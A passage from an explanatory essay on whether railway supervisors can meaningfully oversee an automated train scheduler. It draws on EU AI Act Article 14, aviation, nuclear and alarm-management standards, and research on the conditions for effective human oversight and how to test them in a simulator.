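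| Safety component of a train or aircraft | High-risk under Annex I, Section B | Only through railway or aviation law |

### More specific rules in other sectors

Guidance from aviation, nuclear power and the process industries is closer to what a display designer needs. Railways are not required to follow it, but each document settles something that Article 14 leaves open.

In the second issue of its concept paper on machine learning, from 2024, the European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) sets objectives for developers who want approval for AI systems. One is to define when an explanation will be available to the user, considering how urgent the situation is, what the user needs and how the explanation will affect operations. For E and L, the developer would have to decide what appears at 09:51 and what remains at 10:04. The paper does not prescribe these choices, but a reviewer can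 check that the developer has made them.

The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission's staff use NUREG-0700 to review control-room interfaces. Revision 3, from 2020, includes guidance that a display should show the actual status of equipment, not just its commanded status. The relief valve light at Three Mile Island would have failed such a review because it showed only the commanded status.

IEC 62682 (second edition, 2022), an international standard for managing alarms in the process industries, reserves the word "alarm" for a condition that requires a timely response from the operator. By that definition, a message that L will wait 2 minutes longer, with nothing for the supervisor to decide, would be status information, while "L first is now better, decide by 10:05" would qualify as an alarm.

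Under the standard's workload benchmarks, an average of about one alarm per operator every ten minutes is likely to be acceptable, and about two is the most an operator can manage. The Italian control centre with 15,000 alarms a day received about 104 every ten minutes, so it would have needed about 52 operators on duty to stay within the upper figure. Dispatching decisions differ from process alarms, so a railway should not adopt these numbers unchecked, but numbers like these give designers something to test against.

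### Can supervisors exercise the oversight they answer for?

Suppose the scheduler sends E first, although a colleague has phoned to report that E has a failed motor. L loses 20 minutes, and an investigator asks who was in charge. The log shows that the supervisor had an override button and did not press it. Formally, a human oversaw the decision, but the supervisor may have been dealing with three other conflicts at the time. Saghafian, Alsos and colleagues (2025), in *Balancing Automation and Human Oversight*, observe that operators remain ultimately responsible even as they become less involved in the system and understand it less.

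The review is small, drawing on 12 articles that mention oversight, but it reports that people in automated vehicles often need about 27 seconds to recover from another task before they can take over. If dispatchers needed as long, a supervisor who ended a telephone call 20 seconds before the deadline for L would already be too late.

*On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight* (Sterz, Hermanns and colleagues, 2024) summarises critics' case against mandated oversight. People rely on automated systems too much or too little, and remedies such as training and confidence scores have helped inconsistently. Requiring oversight may therefore do little except make a flawed system look acceptable. It is also ironic that organisations buy such software to improve on human decisions and then appoint humans to check it.

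Sterz and colleagues accept that the evidence is mixed but argue that oversight can work under four conditions. The person needs:

- *Causal power:* an action that really changes the outcome. A supervisor has lost this if the "reject" button still lights up at 10:07, when L can no longer enter on time.
- *Epistemic access:* enough knowledge of the situation to recognise the risk and choose a remedy. Someone who cannot see that E's position report is overdue lacks it.
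- *Self-control:* the ability to decide on an action and carry it out. Fatigue can undermine this, and so can work so dull that anyone's mind would wander.
- *Fitting intentions:* the wish to reduce the risk. A manager who reprimands dispatchers for every rejected recommendation works against it.

Sterz and colleagues argue that the first three together are enough to make a person morally responsible. This also answers the objection. If one of the three is missing, naming a supervisor does not make that person morally responsible for the result, even if a law or a job description assigns the task. Their argument is about moral responsibility, but a court could apply a different test.

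A railway can also test these conditions. *How to Test for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements in AI Regulation?* (2025) treats Article 14 as a set of abilities, such as interpreting outputs correctly and overriding them when necessary. In a simulator, a railway can show supervisors wrong plans and record how many they notice, how often they then choose a better order, and how often the change takes effect before the deadline. If they notice 80% of the wrong plans, choose a better order for 75% of those, and make 90% of those changes in time, they correct 0.80 × 0.75 × 0.90 = 54% of the errors. The separate figures show which step to improve, since a better explanation cannot help much if most failures come from a slow telephone call to the signal setter.

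Design can also reduce the number of decisions that need a person. Sterz and colleagues describe a method in which software proposes a set of answers that contains the correct one with a guaranteed minimum probability. The software acts if the set has one answer, and a person chooses if it has several. For certain tasks, this has made joint decisions more accurate. For E and L, a forecast range of 10:05 to 10:09 leaves both orders in the set, so the supervisor would choose. If E were only 2 minutes late, the scheduler would proceed alone. The supervisor would face fewer decisions, each with a real choice, but would also lose the practice that easy cases provide, as Bainbridge warned.

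The critics are right that oversight can exist only on paper, and Article 14 does little to prevent this because it sets no minimum level of performance for the person overseeing the system. Green, whose analysis of 41 policy documents Sterz and colleagues cite, wants evidence that people can oversee a system before they are required to. A simulator test would provide that evidence for a scheduler. If supervisors failed the test on conflicts that appear less than two minutes before the deadline, the railway could let the scheduler decide those cases and hold the people who configure it responsible for those decisions.
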